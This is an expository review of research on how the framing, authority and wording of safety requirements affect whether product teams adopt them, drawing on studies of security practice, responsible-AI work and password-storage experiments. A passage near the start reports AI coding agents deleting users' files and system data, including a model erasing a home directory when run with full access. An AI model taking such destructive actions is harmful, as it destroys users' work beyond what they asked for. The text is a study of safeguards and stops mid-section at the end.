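# How the framing of safety requirements affects their uptake by product teams

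## Background: safety requirements, product teams and three meanings of framing

A safety requirement is a condition that a product should meet so that it does not cause harm. The term covers security requirements, which guard against attackers, and alignment requirements, which concern whether an AI system behaves as its users and makers intend. For instance, a company might require that an AI model show little sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A control is a concrete measure that meets a requirement, such as a confirmation step, a filter or a test. The product team consists of the managers, designers and engineers who decide what goes into a product and make it. They also have to build the controls, which takes time they could spend on features that customers want.

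Safety, security and alignment staff can present the same control to product teams as something that makes the product better (a quality framing) or as a limit the product must meet whatever its other benefits (a constraint framing). Any effect of this choice on what the teams do is hard to study, because the two presentations seldom differ only in wording.

One example of a safety requirement is that an AI assistant working directly on a user's computer must ask before it deletes the user's files. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), an instruction as harmless as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. Of the reports of damage by AI agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% involved harm outside the current project, to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as access keys. Some makers already put the requirement in writing.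 *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces the instructions of one coding agent, which may edit files and run tests freely but must get confirmation before it deletes anything, and may not treat one approval as covering later actions. If the user explicitly asks for more autonomy, the agent may proceed without asking.

### Who writes the requirements and who carries them out

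Requirements come from laws, industry standards, customers, a company's own guidelines and its specialist safety teams. For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners from 15 companies. They found that projects outside regulated fields usually start without security requirements, because companies expect customers to supply them and customers rarely can. In regulated fields such as banking or car-making, laws and standards provide a list at the outset. In both cases, ordinary developers do most of the building. Twenty-three of the 26 practitioners described security features as part of developers' everyday duties, and security engineers with deep expertise who help them came up in only four interviews.

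AI companies have more specialists, but the specialists have little power over the product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at US technology companies. These staff had some freedom to find and measure problems, but getting product teams to fix them was harder. One applied scientist described the brief for a high-priority launch: release was three months away, and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Several interviewees nevertheless thought it right that product managers, who also answer for cost and usefulness, should make the final decision.

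Product teams in that study also worked to shorter schedules, with goals that ran from two weeks to three months, while the ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. *Security Responses in Software Development* (Lopez, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) draws on time spent inside two British software companies. At one of them, every team followed an eight-week release cycle, with six weeks for planned work and two for repairs and for testing that new code had not broken old functions. A control left out of the plan for the first six weeks has to compete with every other repair for time in the last two.

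Product teams and safety teams also measure success differently. A product team can point to revenue or market share, whereas a safety team's best result is an accident that did not happen. One of the ethics staff complained to Ahlawat and colleagues that ethics arguments could never match a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric". Many companies settle such questions by A/B test, in which they give two versions of a product to different users at random and compare the results. This method is poorly suited to the confirmation step, because a test lasting a few weeks will register the extra click required of every user but will probably miss the rare lost folder.

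These differences show up in what gets built first. Of the 26 practitioners in the study by Hermann and colleagues, 22 regarded security features as important but secondary to functionality. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025) reports much the same from 19 experts at 12 German companies. One manager said that customers never dare to say they do not need security, but then rank features above it. The pattern also holds for responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, more than 120 of which contain reports that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development.

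### From intention to fewer harms

Uptake means how far a team acts on a requirement. A team may intend to add the confirmation step and put it on a plan, or adopt the step by shipping it in one release. It may also sustain the step, keeping it working through later redesigns while users leave it switched on. The purpose of the step is for fewer people to lose files. A researcher can measure intention, adoption, sustained use or file loss, but a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

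Practitioners' intentions often don't lead to adoption. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI since the studies of 2019 to 2022, but that they did not always prioritise it in daily work. Similarly, Lopez and colleagues cite security research in which developers liked activities meant to raise awareness, such as access to testers who attack a system on request, but did not necessarily change their behaviour afterwards. Most of the evidence is about awareness and intention, not adoption. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, which mainly record what people say they think and do. Three observed practitioners at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

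Initial adoption is also a poor guide to lasting use. Of the practitioners Hermann and colleagues interviewed, 15 described a baseline of security features that teams build once and then rarely extend, and 17 said that maintenance amounts to small fixes and library updates. A control can also run every day without anyone acting on it. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, the ethics team had built a fairness measure into the A/B testing system, so that engineers saw it beside the business figures. One employee said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

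The step from use to fewer harms is the least certain. Mattukat and colleagues point out that many tools and frameworks for secure development exist, but cybercrime figures show no improvement. This is weak evidence against the tools, since crime also depends on how many attackers and targets there are, and the figures might have been worse without the tools. The file-deletion case is a clearer example. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox unless a user decides otherwise, which keeps its edits inside the current project. That is a safe default, a tool or setting that gives the safe result unless someone deliberately changes it. OpenAI had adopted this control and kept it running, but in July 2026 its model GPT-5.6 still deleted users' files, in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI's Thibault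 Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had enabled full access and turned the sandbox off. He explained that the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, in order to set up a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake.

Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to uptake. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that could cause data loss. If a product team adds a confirmation step and switches to a better model in the same month, and deletions then drop, the step may have contributed nothing to the decrease. Harm is also hard to count. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that show whether the user noticed the damage, 10% describe users who noticed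 only later and 8% describe users who never noticed. People seldom report a loss they have not noticed, so the true shares are probably higher.

### Three things that people call framing

In its narrowest sense, framing is the wording of a message. A gain frame states the benefit of an act ("asking first keeps users' work safe"), and a loss frame states the harm of not doing it ("if we don't ask first, users will lose work"). Everything else stays the same, including the control, the deadline and the person who decides.

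Framing can also mean the category a team assigns to the requirement. A feature goes into the queue of planned work, where a manager weighs it against other features. A defect gets a severity rating and a place in the repair list. A rule applies to every release and does not have to be prioritized each time. The category usually determines what the team measures: use and satisfaction for a feature, the number of open faults for a defect, and pass or fail for a rule.

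A requirement also has some degree of authority behind it, meaning who can waive it and what happens if the team misses it. A problem is launch-blocking if it is enough on its own to stop a release. A mild note from someone who can delay a launch may carry more force than a stern memo from someone who can't.

Two versions of the file-deletion requirement show how easily these meanings of framing can be confused. In the first, the safety team writes that asking before deleting files protects users' work and makes the product more reliable. In the second, it writes that no release may go out if tests show unapproved deletions above a set rate.

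| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Users keep their work and the product is more reliable | The product must stay under a limit on harm |
| Measurement | Satisfaction, complaints, general reliability; no pass mark | Rate of unapproved deletions in tests, against a set limit |
| Authority | The product manager ranks it against other work and can postpone it | The release stops unless someone with the power to waive the limit does so |

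Version one does not mention authority, which in practice leaves the decision with the product manager. Version two adds work as well as changing the wording. If the limit were one unapproved deletion in 10,000 attempts, a team would need about 30,000 independent test runs without a failure to state with 95% confidence that the product's failure rate was below that limit. Testing on that scale might put teams off, or it might make them take the problem seriously for the first time.

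Suppose researchers sent each version to half of a large group of product teams. Let U(reason, measurement, authority) be the share of teams that ship the confirmation step, where each property is 0 if it follows version one and 1 if it follows version two. The study would estimate U(1,1,1) − U(0,0,0). This difference is the sum of seven possible effects: one for each property changed alone, one for each of the three pairs (two changes together may do more or less than their sum), and one for the combination of all three. Separating them requires testing all eight possible versions. Some of the other six would be natural to write. For example, a safety team could say that the step protects users' work and that no release may go out above the set rate. Comparing that text with version two would isolate the effect of the reason, since the measurement and the authority would be identical.

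Real companies also mix framing with authority, though not by design. Staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they sometimes presented ethics work as a response to regulation and sometimes as product quality, and that the regulatory argument was more effective. But that argument had lawyers behind it. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, this overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. The preference for regulation may therefore reflect who could stop the work, and we can learn little from these interviews about which framing product teams found more persuasive.

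### Safety inside the quality standard

The two framings also overlap in formal standards. ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard that defines quality for software and other information technology products, added safety in its second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023). Safety is now one of nine quality characteristics, alongside others such as functional suitability and security. A draft of the companion standard on measurement (ISO/IEC, 2026) repeats the change. A safety team that calls its confirmation step a matter of product quality is therefore using "quality" in its official sense.

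The standard treats limits on a product as part of its quality. *ISO 25010*, an online guide to the standard, defines safety as the degree to which a product avoids states that endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Safety has five parts, including hazard warning and "operational constraint", the degree to which a product keeps its operation within safe bounds when it meets a hazard. If a user's files count as property, a block on unapproved deletion is an operational constraint and the question on the screen is a hazard warning. ISO/IEC also intends teams to use the model for design objectives and acceptance criteria, so the same characteristic can be a goal to work towards or a condition the product must meet.

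None of this settles how much priority the confirmation step should get. Under functional suitability, the standard's example of a well-fitted product is one that provides the steps a task needs and leaves out unnecessary ones. A product manager could cite that passage against the confirmation step as fairly as a safety engineer could cite the safety characteristic in its favor. Treating a control as a matter of quality lets the team compare it with other qualities, but the team still has to decide which comes first.

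### Three fields that study uptake

Secure by design is the policy that makers, not customers, should remove security weaknesses, and do so while building the product. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has campaigned for it since 2023. In the study by Hermann and colleagues, all but one of the participants said their companies followed some form of security by design, but most of the companies had no specific process for it. In ten interviews, cost was a reason why security was not prioritized over functions early on.

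DevSecOps (development, security and operations) builds security work into the continuous process by which teams write, test and release software. Automated checks run whenever a developer changes the code. A check is called a gate if the code or product must pass it before going forward. These systems keep records, so researchers can see whether a team fixed a fault and how long it took, which gets them closer to measuring adoption and sustained use than interviews do. But a gate changes how a requirement is enforced, so its success is not evidence that any particular wording works.

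Safety-culture research developed in factories, nuclear plants and other workplaces where mistakes can kill people. One of its central measures is safety climate, employees' shared view of how much safety matters in practice, judged by what managers reward and enforce. Security researchers have taken up a similar idea. As Lopez and colleagues describe it, companies want a culture in which staff comply with security policy and feel personally committed to it, but commitment does not guarantee compliance. When official procedures get in the way of the job, workers devise workarounds.

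## How the wording of a requirement affects the person who reads it

Wording is the easiest part of a safety requirement to study, because researchers can assign different texts at random and keep everything else the same. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with health advice, and a few researchers have since tried it with industrial workers, website owners and software engineers. Whether the text describes a benefit or a harm usually makes little difference. Telling readers that they have an obligation has more effect, partly because they may not have known about it.

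### Gain and loss frames

Research on framing goes back to a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In the problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One treatment is certain to save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain treatment. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, most people prefer the gamble. People tend to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when trying to escape a loss.

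In *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, Graf-Vlachy (2023) asked 124 open-source developers to imagine that faulty work would make them miss a deadline by six weeks. They could cut non-essential features, which would certainly recover two weeks, or simplify the software's architecture, which had a one-in-three chance of recovering all six weeks and a two-in-three chance of causing performance problems and recovering none. Developers were randomly assigned to read about either the time they would recover or the delay that would remain. Seven of the 63 who read about recovered time chose the gamble, compared with 19 of the 61 who read about delay. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34. The decision was hypothetical, and only about 9% of the developers invited finished the survey, but because of the random assignment, these weaknesses are unlikely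 to explain the gap.

In this study, the loss frame made engineers less careful, since more of them risked the software's performance for a chance to avoid the delay. This should worry safety teams that use loss frames to make engineers more careful. The effect probably depends largely on which loss the reader has in mind. An engineer who thinks of the confirmation step as two more weeks of delay may be more willing to risk shipping without it than one who thinks of lost files, but Graf-Vlachy did not test that comparison.

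Safety teams, however, usually recommend one act rather than offer a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. They then have to choose between a gain frame and a loss frame, and psychologists disagree about which should be more effective. Some expect loss frames to work better in general, because people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Others expect loss frames to work better for acts that may bring bad news, such as cancer screening, and gain frames for low-risk habits, such as exercise.

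Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues (2020), in *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior*, tested gain and loss framing on security decisions that affected people's pay. In a laboratory in Valencia, they gave 120 recent online shoppers money to buy a desktop wallpaper. Participants kept what was left, minus anything they lost in a simulated cyberattack. A pop-up message advised everyone to navigate safely. For half of them it also mentioned the chance of winning the largest possible payment, and for the other half the risk of losing part of it. Each person then made five decisions, such as whether to wait a minute for a secure connection and whether to pay €2 to a trusted seller or take a free download from an untrusted one. These decisions set the probability of an attack, between 5% and 65%. The probability averaged 28.4% among people who read the loss message and 33.2% among those who read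 the gain message.

The result is fragile. None of the five decisions alone differed significantly between the groups, and all 120 people chose the secure connection. The researchers put the experiment's statistical power at about 0.64, so it would have missed a real effect of this size about a third of the time. The participants also came from a larger experiment with 600 people and several different warnings, so this was one of several possible comparisons. Finally, the shoppers were protecting their own money, whereas a developer who leaves out a confirmation step does not lose any files.

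What readers remember can also change how they respond to a frame. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013) reports two experiments on memory and framing together. In one, people who had a near miss in mind chose the safer option more often when they read a gain frame. In the other, everyone read a loss frame. People who had in mind an attack that destroyed data were more likely to choose the safer option than people who had a near miss in mind, and people who remembered a false alarm were less likely to. So after a safety team raises a false alarm, people may be less likely to choose the safer option next time, however well the team words its message.

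### What the pooled results show

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) collects 30 meta-analyses, each about a choice that writers of persuasive messages face. Across 165 studies comparing gain and loss frames, with 50,780 participants, the average correlation was 0.016 in favour of gain frames, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If about half of all readers follow a piece of advice, a correlation of 0.016 means that roughly 51 in 100 follow the gain-framed version and 49 in 100 follow the loss-framed version.

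An average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions, so O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall. It ran from 0.149 in favour of loss frames to 0.180 in favour of gain frames. On the same conversion, a team that always picks the gain frame might persuade 18 more readers in 100 on one occasion and 15 fewer on the next. The laboratory result from Valencia works out at about 0.21 in favour of loss frames, which is outside the interval, but with 120 participants the estimate could easily be off by 0.18 in either direction.

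Studies give some support to the theory that the better frame depends on the act, but the differences are tiny. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) pooled 53 studies of messages that encourage people to get checked for disease. Loss frames were more persuasive, as the theory predicts, but with an effect size of only 0.04. According to Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, O'Keefe and Jensen's earlier meta-analysis of 93 studies on disease prevention messages found a similarly small advantage for gain frames, which came from messages about dental hygiene.

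Defenders of framing reply that it works under the right conditions and that averages conceal this. Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007), in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*, responded to the analysis of prevention messages by pointing to newer approaches that could make framing more effective. O'Keefe and Hoeken later tested whether specifying conditions helps, using every kind of message choice for which they had enough data. In 90 of the 93 cases where researchers had specified something about the message or the audience, the prediction interval still included effects in both directions. The same was true in 211 of 214 cases with two conditions specified. This is a strong answer, but it covers only conditions that at least ten studies share, and no such body of studies exists for product teams.

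Some other choices mattered more, such as how much evidence to include. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less, with an effect size of 0.225 and a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. Only two of the 30 choices, including this one, had an interval that excluded an effect in the opposite direction. A safety team would therefore probably do better to attach ten more incident reports than to worry about whether its opening sentence is about keeping files or losing them. O'Keefe and Hoeken add that two messages can differ little in persuasiveness and both still persuade people well.

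### Promotion and prevention focus

The framing that works best may depend on the reader's outlook. The psychologist Tory Higgins distinguished two ways of pursuing a goal. People with a promotion focus eagerly seek gains and think about ideals, achievement and growth, while people with a prevention focus vigilantly try to avoid losses and think about duty and responsibility. His idea implies that a message works best when it matches the reader's focus, which psychologists call regulatory fit. If that is right, a safety team should tell a manager who wants growth that a confirmation step will win users' trust, and tell an engineer who handles incidents that it will stop users losing their files.

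*Encouraging Prevention and Detection Safety Behaviors*, a set of slides by Britton and Jex from a 2013 symposium, reports a test of gain and loss framing on 408 workers in production, construction and mining. In an online survey, some workers read messages about protecting their hearing, by wearing hearing protection and fitting a muffler to noisy equipment. Others read about checking for trouble, by taking a noise reading and having their hearing screened. The researchers assigned each worker a gain frame, a loss frame or a neutral statement that the behaviour was important. Following earlier health research, they reasoned that people protect themselves to gain something (a promotion focus) and get checked to stop a problem getting worse (a prevention focus). They therefore expected gain frames to work better for protection and loss frames to work better for checking.

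For protection, the frame made no detectable difference. For checking, average intention was higher after gain messages (4.16) than after loss messages (3.90), the opposite of the prediction. The effect was small, and the evidence for it is a little weaker than reported. Britton and Jex report p values below 0.05 and 0.01, but one of their test statistics (F = 3.76 with 1 and 193 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p value of about 0.054.

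Britton and Jex offer several explanations, including messages that were too wordy and a threat that did not seem serious. They also wonder whether workers see all safety behaviour as a way of gaining something. If so, a quality framing would suit safety requirements in general, but the researchers thought of this only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other data. They matched messages to behaviours and used each worker's habitual focus only as a control variable, so the experiment does not show whether matching messages to people would work.

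There is more evidence from safety training, but it is less precise. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, pooled 666 effects from 157 studies and noted whether each programme motivated people through promotion or prevention. Both kinds improved safety, by different mechanisms. This comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because the two kinds of programme may also differ in content, length and workplace. It does suggest that a safety team can start without first finding the one right focus.

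Two other results from Bisbey and colleagues matter more for product teams. Training had smaller effects on outcomes further removed from the classroom, with an effect of 1.18 standard deviations on learning, 0.61 on whether people applied what they had learned, and only 0.26 on overall indicators of safety. A message that improves understanding or intention may likewise do much less to prevent harm. Effects were also generally weaker when training aimed to protect people outside the organisation instead of its own employees. The users whose files an AI assistant might delete are outsiders in this sense, so results from hearing protection, where workers protect their own hearing, may overstate what a message can do for those users.

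### Stating an obligation

People who read a constraint framing learn that they are expected to comply, which they would not learn from a gain or loss frame alone. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, tested the effect of the language of obligation by itself. They gave postgraduate students a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design. The control group read a list of "ideas", in which the system "might" measure calorie intake. In the first experiment, with 42 students, the treatment group read the same list as "requirements", in which the system "shall" measure it. In the second, with 34 students, the treatment group's requirements also had five levels of priority. Expert judges scored the designs from 1 to 5 without knowing which list each student had read.

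| | Originality | Practicality | Importance of the list, as rated by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 | 3.14 |
| Experiment 1: requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 | 4.10 |
| Experiment 2: ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 | 2.29 |
| Experiment 2: prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.94 |

Students who read "shall" took the list of requirements more seriously and produced more practical but less original designs. A safety team might accept that trade. A team that reads "the assistant shall ask before deleting files" might build a sensible confirmation step but not think of a recycle bin that makes deletion harmless. The experiments do not show that "shall" gets requirements built more often, because the judges scored paper sketches and did not count which features appeared in them. The requirements were also not about safety.

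Graf-Vlachy objects to calling this kind of comparison framing, arguing that a task with "requirements" differs in substance from a task with "ideas". The objection is fair if framing means describing the same thing in two ways, since "shall" and "might" give students different information. But safety teams face the same choice of wording when they write to product teams, so the result is useful whether or not it counts as framing.

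Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, tested how the language of obligation affects what people do. They looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, a service that records how visitors use a site, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. German data-protection authorities consider this a breach of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and a German court had recently agreed. The researchers told some of the 4,594 website owners in the experiment that the fault harmed their visitors' privacy, others that it broke the law, and others that it broke the law and could bring a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. They told a control group nothing, and then scanned every site four times a day to see who fixed the fault.

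After about five weeks, 30% of the owners who read about privacy had fixed the problem, compared with 43% of those who read about the law, 50% of those who read about the law and the fine, and 7% of the control group. These differences are in behaviour rather than intention, and they are far larger than the typical gap between gain and loss frames.

The comparison was not quite fair to the privacy argument, because it set a weak reason against a strong one. Maass and colleagues concede that the setting does little for privacy in practice. The law applied to every owner, whichever message they read, but some may have learned of it only from the legal messages. A website owner may also have to pay a fine personally, which is rarely true of an employee on a product team. Staff who told Ahlawat and colleagues that the regulatory argument worked best had the support of lawyers. The website experiment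 suggests that the argument can also work without that support, in a letter from a stranger, provided that the reader believes the law is real.

The sender also affected how many owners fixed the problem. Maass and colleagues varied whether the message came from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group, and whether it arrived by email or by letter. The share of owners who fixed the problem ranged from 18% for an email about privacy from the computer science group to 61% for a letter about the law and the fine from the law group. A safety team may therefore gain more from having the right person sign a requirement than from improving its wording.

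One month into the study, the researchers sent reminders to owners who had not acted, and accidentally used the version with the fine for everyone who had received a letter from the law group. The owners who had first read a milder letter did not catch up. Just over three weeks later, 69% of those who had first read about the law alone and 70% of those who had first read about privacy had still not fixed the site, compared with 55% of those who had read about the fine from the start. Maass and colleagues suspect that some people recognised the letterhead and did not read on. The comparison was unplanned and had no control group, but it counts against opening gently and keeping the stronger argument for later.

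Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5% of the sites that had complied were in breach again, although owners had to change the setting only once. Of the owners who acted, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether instead of changing the setting, whichever message they had read. A product team could similarly meet a limit on unapproved deletions by removing the assistant's ability to delete files, which users might dislike.

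### Imposed and chosen motives

An obligation can get people to act without making them want to. Self-determination theory, which psychologists use to study motivation at school and at work, places motives on a scale by how freely people act. *Software security in practice* (Assal, Morkonda and colleagues, 2025) applied this scale to interviews with 13 professional developers about security work at 15 companies.

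| Place on the scale | What drives the person | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | Nothing: the person feels unable to act, sees no point in it or resists it | No budget or tools; a belief that nobody attacks small firms |
| External regulation | Rewards and penalties | Fear of an audit; pressure from managers; promotion |
| Introjected regulation | Pride and self-pressure | A "security certified" badge on the staff website |
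| Identified regulation | A belief that the goal matters personally | Seeing what a flaw in one's own code could do |
| Integrated regulation | Full acceptance of the goal | Professional responsibility; concern for users |
| Intrinsic motivation | Enjoyment of the work itself | Trying to submit code that reviewers cannot fault |

On this theory, "you must ask before deleting files" gives a developer an external motive. The rule should work while somebody is checking, but it gives the developer no reason to do more than it demands. "Here is what happened to a user whose folder the assistant deleted" gives the developer a reason they may come to share. The theory links such motives with more engagement, better performance and more creativity. People can also accept a rule as their own once they see the point of it, so safety teams need not drop the rule, and the theory favours a "must" with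 a reason over a "must" alone.

Orders may also provoke resistance. Psychologists call the urge to push back against a perceived loss of freedom reactance. Self-determination theory counts defiance as a form of amotivation. In a study by Assal and colleagues, one participant described a colleague who refused to use a programming framework properly despite repeated arguments with the manager.

The best evidence that freedom matters comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken's comparison of message choices. In 42 studies with 22,233 participants, adding a phrase such as "but you are free to refuse" to a request raised compliance with an effect size of 0.175, roughly the difference between 41 and 59 people in 100 complying. That is about ten times the average difference between gain and loss frames. But the phrase fits only a request that people can refuse, so a safety team cannot honestly add it to a launch-blocking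 limit. The team can still leave the method open. For example, it can set a limit on the rate of unapproved deletions and let the product team choose between a confirmation step, a recycle bin and something better. This is an extrapolation, because the studies did not test it.

Open resistance was rare among the website owners, even though many of them had read about a possible fine. Of the 764 who contacted Maass and colleagues, 19 complained and 260 thanked them. These figures would not include people who resented the message and ignored it.

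Assal and colleagues found that developers with internal motives were more willing to adopt security practices than those who acted only under outside pressure. The study cannot show that the motives caused the difference, because the same 13 people described both their motives and their practices, nobody measured how secure their code was, and developers who already work in careful teams may come to care about security as a result. Some of the interviews also show that outside motives can be strong. One developer, whose company faced regular audits in which inspectors looked through every code review, said the firm would have no customers without the certificate. Another put security second because after a bad security decision "nobody would blame me as much" as for a bug in the product's functions. Changing who got the blame might have influenced that developer more than a better explanation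 of the risks.

### Motives before and after adoption

Different motives may matter at different times. Mihelič, Hovelja and Vrhovec (2025), in *Factors influencing the adoption of secure software engineering practices*, surveyed 463 people who worked in software development, 202 with no experience of secure engineering practices and 261 with at least a year of it. They asked how strongly respondents intended to use the practices and estimated how closely each of several beliefs was associated with that intention, holding the other beliefs constant. In the table, 0 means no association, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

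| Belief | No experience | At least a year of experience |
|---|---|---|
| People who matter to me think I should do it | 0.42* | 0.04 |
| I know the newest practices | 0.26* | 0.11 |
| I am aware of the risks to the software | 0.14* | −0.03 |
| It is a good and necessary thing to do | 0.09 | 0.67* |
| It is easy to do | 0.05 | 0.19* |
| It makes software more secure | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Among newcomers, other people's opinions had the strongest link with intention. That link was almost absent among people with experience, whose own view of the practices mattered most. The two groups' confidence intervals do not overlap for either belief, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern fits the idea that people start because others expect it and continue because they have come to agree. If so, it would make sense for a safety team to have a respected colleague introduce a new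 control, and then to work on making it easy to work with.

Mihelič and colleagues surveyed each participant once, over two days in April 2022, so this study can't establish cause either. It compared different people rather than tracking changes in the same people. Those who tried secure practices and disliked them may have given up or left, in which case the experienced group would look enthusiastic even if experience persuaded no one. The study again measured intentions rather than behavior.

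The survey cannot show whether people are more willing to adopt a control that they think makes the whole product better. In the last row of the table, a belief that the practices are useful had no significant link with intention in either group. This seems to count against the quality framing, but the questions about usefulness were about withstanding attacks and capturing security requirements. The one question about a wider benefit, lower maintenance costs, fitted poorly with the others, and the researchers dropped it.

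### An appeal to identity

A safety team can also appeal to who its readers are, for instance by writing "as engineers, we look after our users". In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* (2022), Rauf, Lopez and colleagues tested whether developers are more careful about security when they think of themselves as members of a community. They preregistered the experiment, publishing its design before collecting data, and recruited 124 freelance developers from two online marketplaces. One group answered questions about what they do as part of the developer community, another about what they do as individuals, and a third served as a control. Everyone then reviewed two pieces of code with known security flaws and answered open questions about what they noticed and would improve, none of which mentioned security.

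The groups did not differ significantly, and scores were low in all of them. But the priming had failed, because the group that was supposed to identify most strongly with the developer community averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale of identification, while the other two averaged 5.9. The experiment therefore gives no evidence either way about appeals to identity. It also had too few participants to detect anything smaller than a large effect.

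In their written answers, many of the freelancers considered security, but they noticed different problems, proposed different repairs and gave different reasons for them. Rauf and colleagues concluded that efforts to promote secure coding have to suit the circumstances in which each developer works.

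## What changes when a requirement is stated at all

The wording of a requirement can matter only once somebody has written the requirement down, and Hermann and colleagues found that in unregulated fields often nobody does. The clearest randomised evidence on the effects of leaving a requirement unstated comes from a series of experiments on password storage.

To store passwords securely, a website replaces each one with a hash, which it computes from the password and a random value called a salt, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse. Because of the salt, a thief who copies the database must guess each password separately, and a deliberately slow function makes each guess take more computing time.

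### Students and hired freelancers

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours in a laboratory to finish the registration page of a social network. They told half of the students to store users' passwords securely. The other half heard nothing about security and believed the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. Of the other 20, two tried and neither succeeded.

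The experiment also compared two frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build websites. Spring includes a function that hashes and salts passwords, while students using JavaServer Faces had to write their own or find a library. Among students with the instruction, seven of ten using Spring and five of ten using JavaServer Faces stored passwords securely. The researchers scored the code from 0 to 7, where 6 meets industry standards. All seven secure Spring solutions scored 6, and the other five ranged from 2 to 6. The gap between the frameworks was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the ten Spring students without the instruction handed in a secure solution, even though they had the same function. Better tools may have helped students who already meant to protect the passwords, but only a safe default could have helped the rest. In *Why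 Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, their report on the first round of the experiment, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) found no framework that stored passwords securely by default.

Students in a laboratory know that no real user is at risk, and 15 of the 28 who did not store passwords securely said they would have done so for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired freelancers online to build the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos, and 43 delivered usable work. One guessed that it was a study and was excluded from the statistics. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers told to store passwords securely hashed them, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not told. Freelancers who believed they were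 working for a real, paying client therefore still needed to be asked.

Eighteen freelancers delivered work that stored passwords in plain text, and the supposed client pointed this out and asked for secure storage. Fifteen of them had not been told earlier to store passwords securely. After the request, 12 of the 18 hashed the passwords. The typical freelancer took about three hours to respond. One called it "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes, while another asked for a larger budget.

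Stating the requirement also made developers less likely to take the job. At a fee of €100, 11 of 31 developers accepted the offer when it mentioned security and 12 of 18 when it did not. At €200, the figures were 14 of 20 and 11 of 14. Developers who declined never submitted code, so the two groups who did the work may have differed from the start, which complicates the main result. The lower acceptance rate also shows that developers recognised secure storage as extra work. A product team cannot usually decline a requirement, but it can ask for more time or quietly put the work last.

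Many freelancers who received the instruction still stored passwords insecurely, because knowing what the client wanted did not give them the knowledge they lacked. On their first attempt, three left the passwords in plain text and two encrypted them, which lets anyone who finds the key recover them all. Three used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Of the 13 who hashed them, five used MD5, an outdated and very fast function, without a salt. Only five of the 21 reached a score of 6.

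### Freelancers with AI assistants

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the experiment to see whether AI assistants had made the instruction unnecessary. They recruited 80 freelancers on Upwork and assigned 20 to each of four groups. One group received no extra instruction, one received the sentence "Please use an AI Tool of your choice", one received "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and one received both sentences. The researchers told the freelancers that this was a study, because earlier research had found that a pretend employer made no difference to security. As before, they asked anyone who stored passwords in plain text to fix the submission.

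| Instruction | Mean first score (0 to 7) | Hashed at first, of 20 | Asked to resubmit | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 2 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 4.0 | 16 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 14 | 6 | 3.9 |

The paper's text gives seven resubmission requests for the last group, but its table of individual results shows six, and only six fits the text's total of 41.

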